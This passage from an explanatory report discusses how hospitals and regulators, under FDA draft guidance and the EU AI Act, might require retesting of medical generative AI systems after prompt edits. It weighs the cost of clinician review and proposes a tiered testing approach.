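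None of this is binding. The FDA is collecting comments until October 19, 2026, and Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. The FDA also hasn't specified how many test cases to use and is asking for suggestions.

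Under the European Union's AI Act, a change to a system after its release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment, and a hospital that makes the change itself can take on the provider's duties. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

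The Act's definition is based on a change's effect and doesn't mention prompts, so even a one-sentence prompt edit could qualify if it made the system less accurate than the law requires. The provider can hardly know whether it has without comparing the system before and after the edit.

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for publishing studies of medical language models. McKinney and colleagues say it emphasises transparency and reporting performance on the specific task. It includes items on how researchers designed and selected their prompts and what data they used. But it applies only to publications, so it doesn't require a hospital to test a prompt it has changed.

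### Does a small edit need a full test?

Most of the cost of a full test is human labour. Software can run 2,940 messages twice through each of two configurations in 11,760 requests. If a senior nurse needs two minutes to label a message, labelling them all takes 98 hours. The hospital can reuse the labels to test later edits, as long as nobody tunes a prompt on those messages.

Free text takes far more work to test, because clinicians have to grade new drafts after every change. If two clinicians spend five minutes each on every draft, 2,940 pairs of drafts take 980 hours of clinician time. A team that had to repeat this for each sentence it edited might stop improving the prompt, delay urgent safety fixes, or test many edits together, which makes a harmful one harder to find. The FDA acknowledges, in a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the range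 of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual representative testing.

The objection is right about the cost, but the length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Anthropic's edit was two sentences long. In McLaughlin and colleagues' X-ray test, a four-word instruction nearly doubled MedGemma's accuracy. Other edits may change the output no more than rerunning the old prompt would, and a team can't tell which kind an edit is by reading it.

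A reasonable compromise is to run the automatic part of the test after every edit and use the result to decide how much clinicians read. If turnover stays close to the baseline from the two runs of the old version, and the new version passes its margins and the tests outside the task, clinicians can read only the changed items and a small sample of the rest. If turnover clearly rises, they do the full review. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar order, with automatic checks removing unstable configurations before clinicians review them.

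This shortcut works better for labels than for free text, where automatic graders often miss omissions. A full review is the safer default for a new model or a fine-tuned version, where turnover can be high.

As Lenz notes, US quality rules call for retesting a released device when its design changes, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. A hospital that uses a hosted model should therefore rerun a fixed set of messages regularly, for example every month, even if it hasn't changed the prompt.
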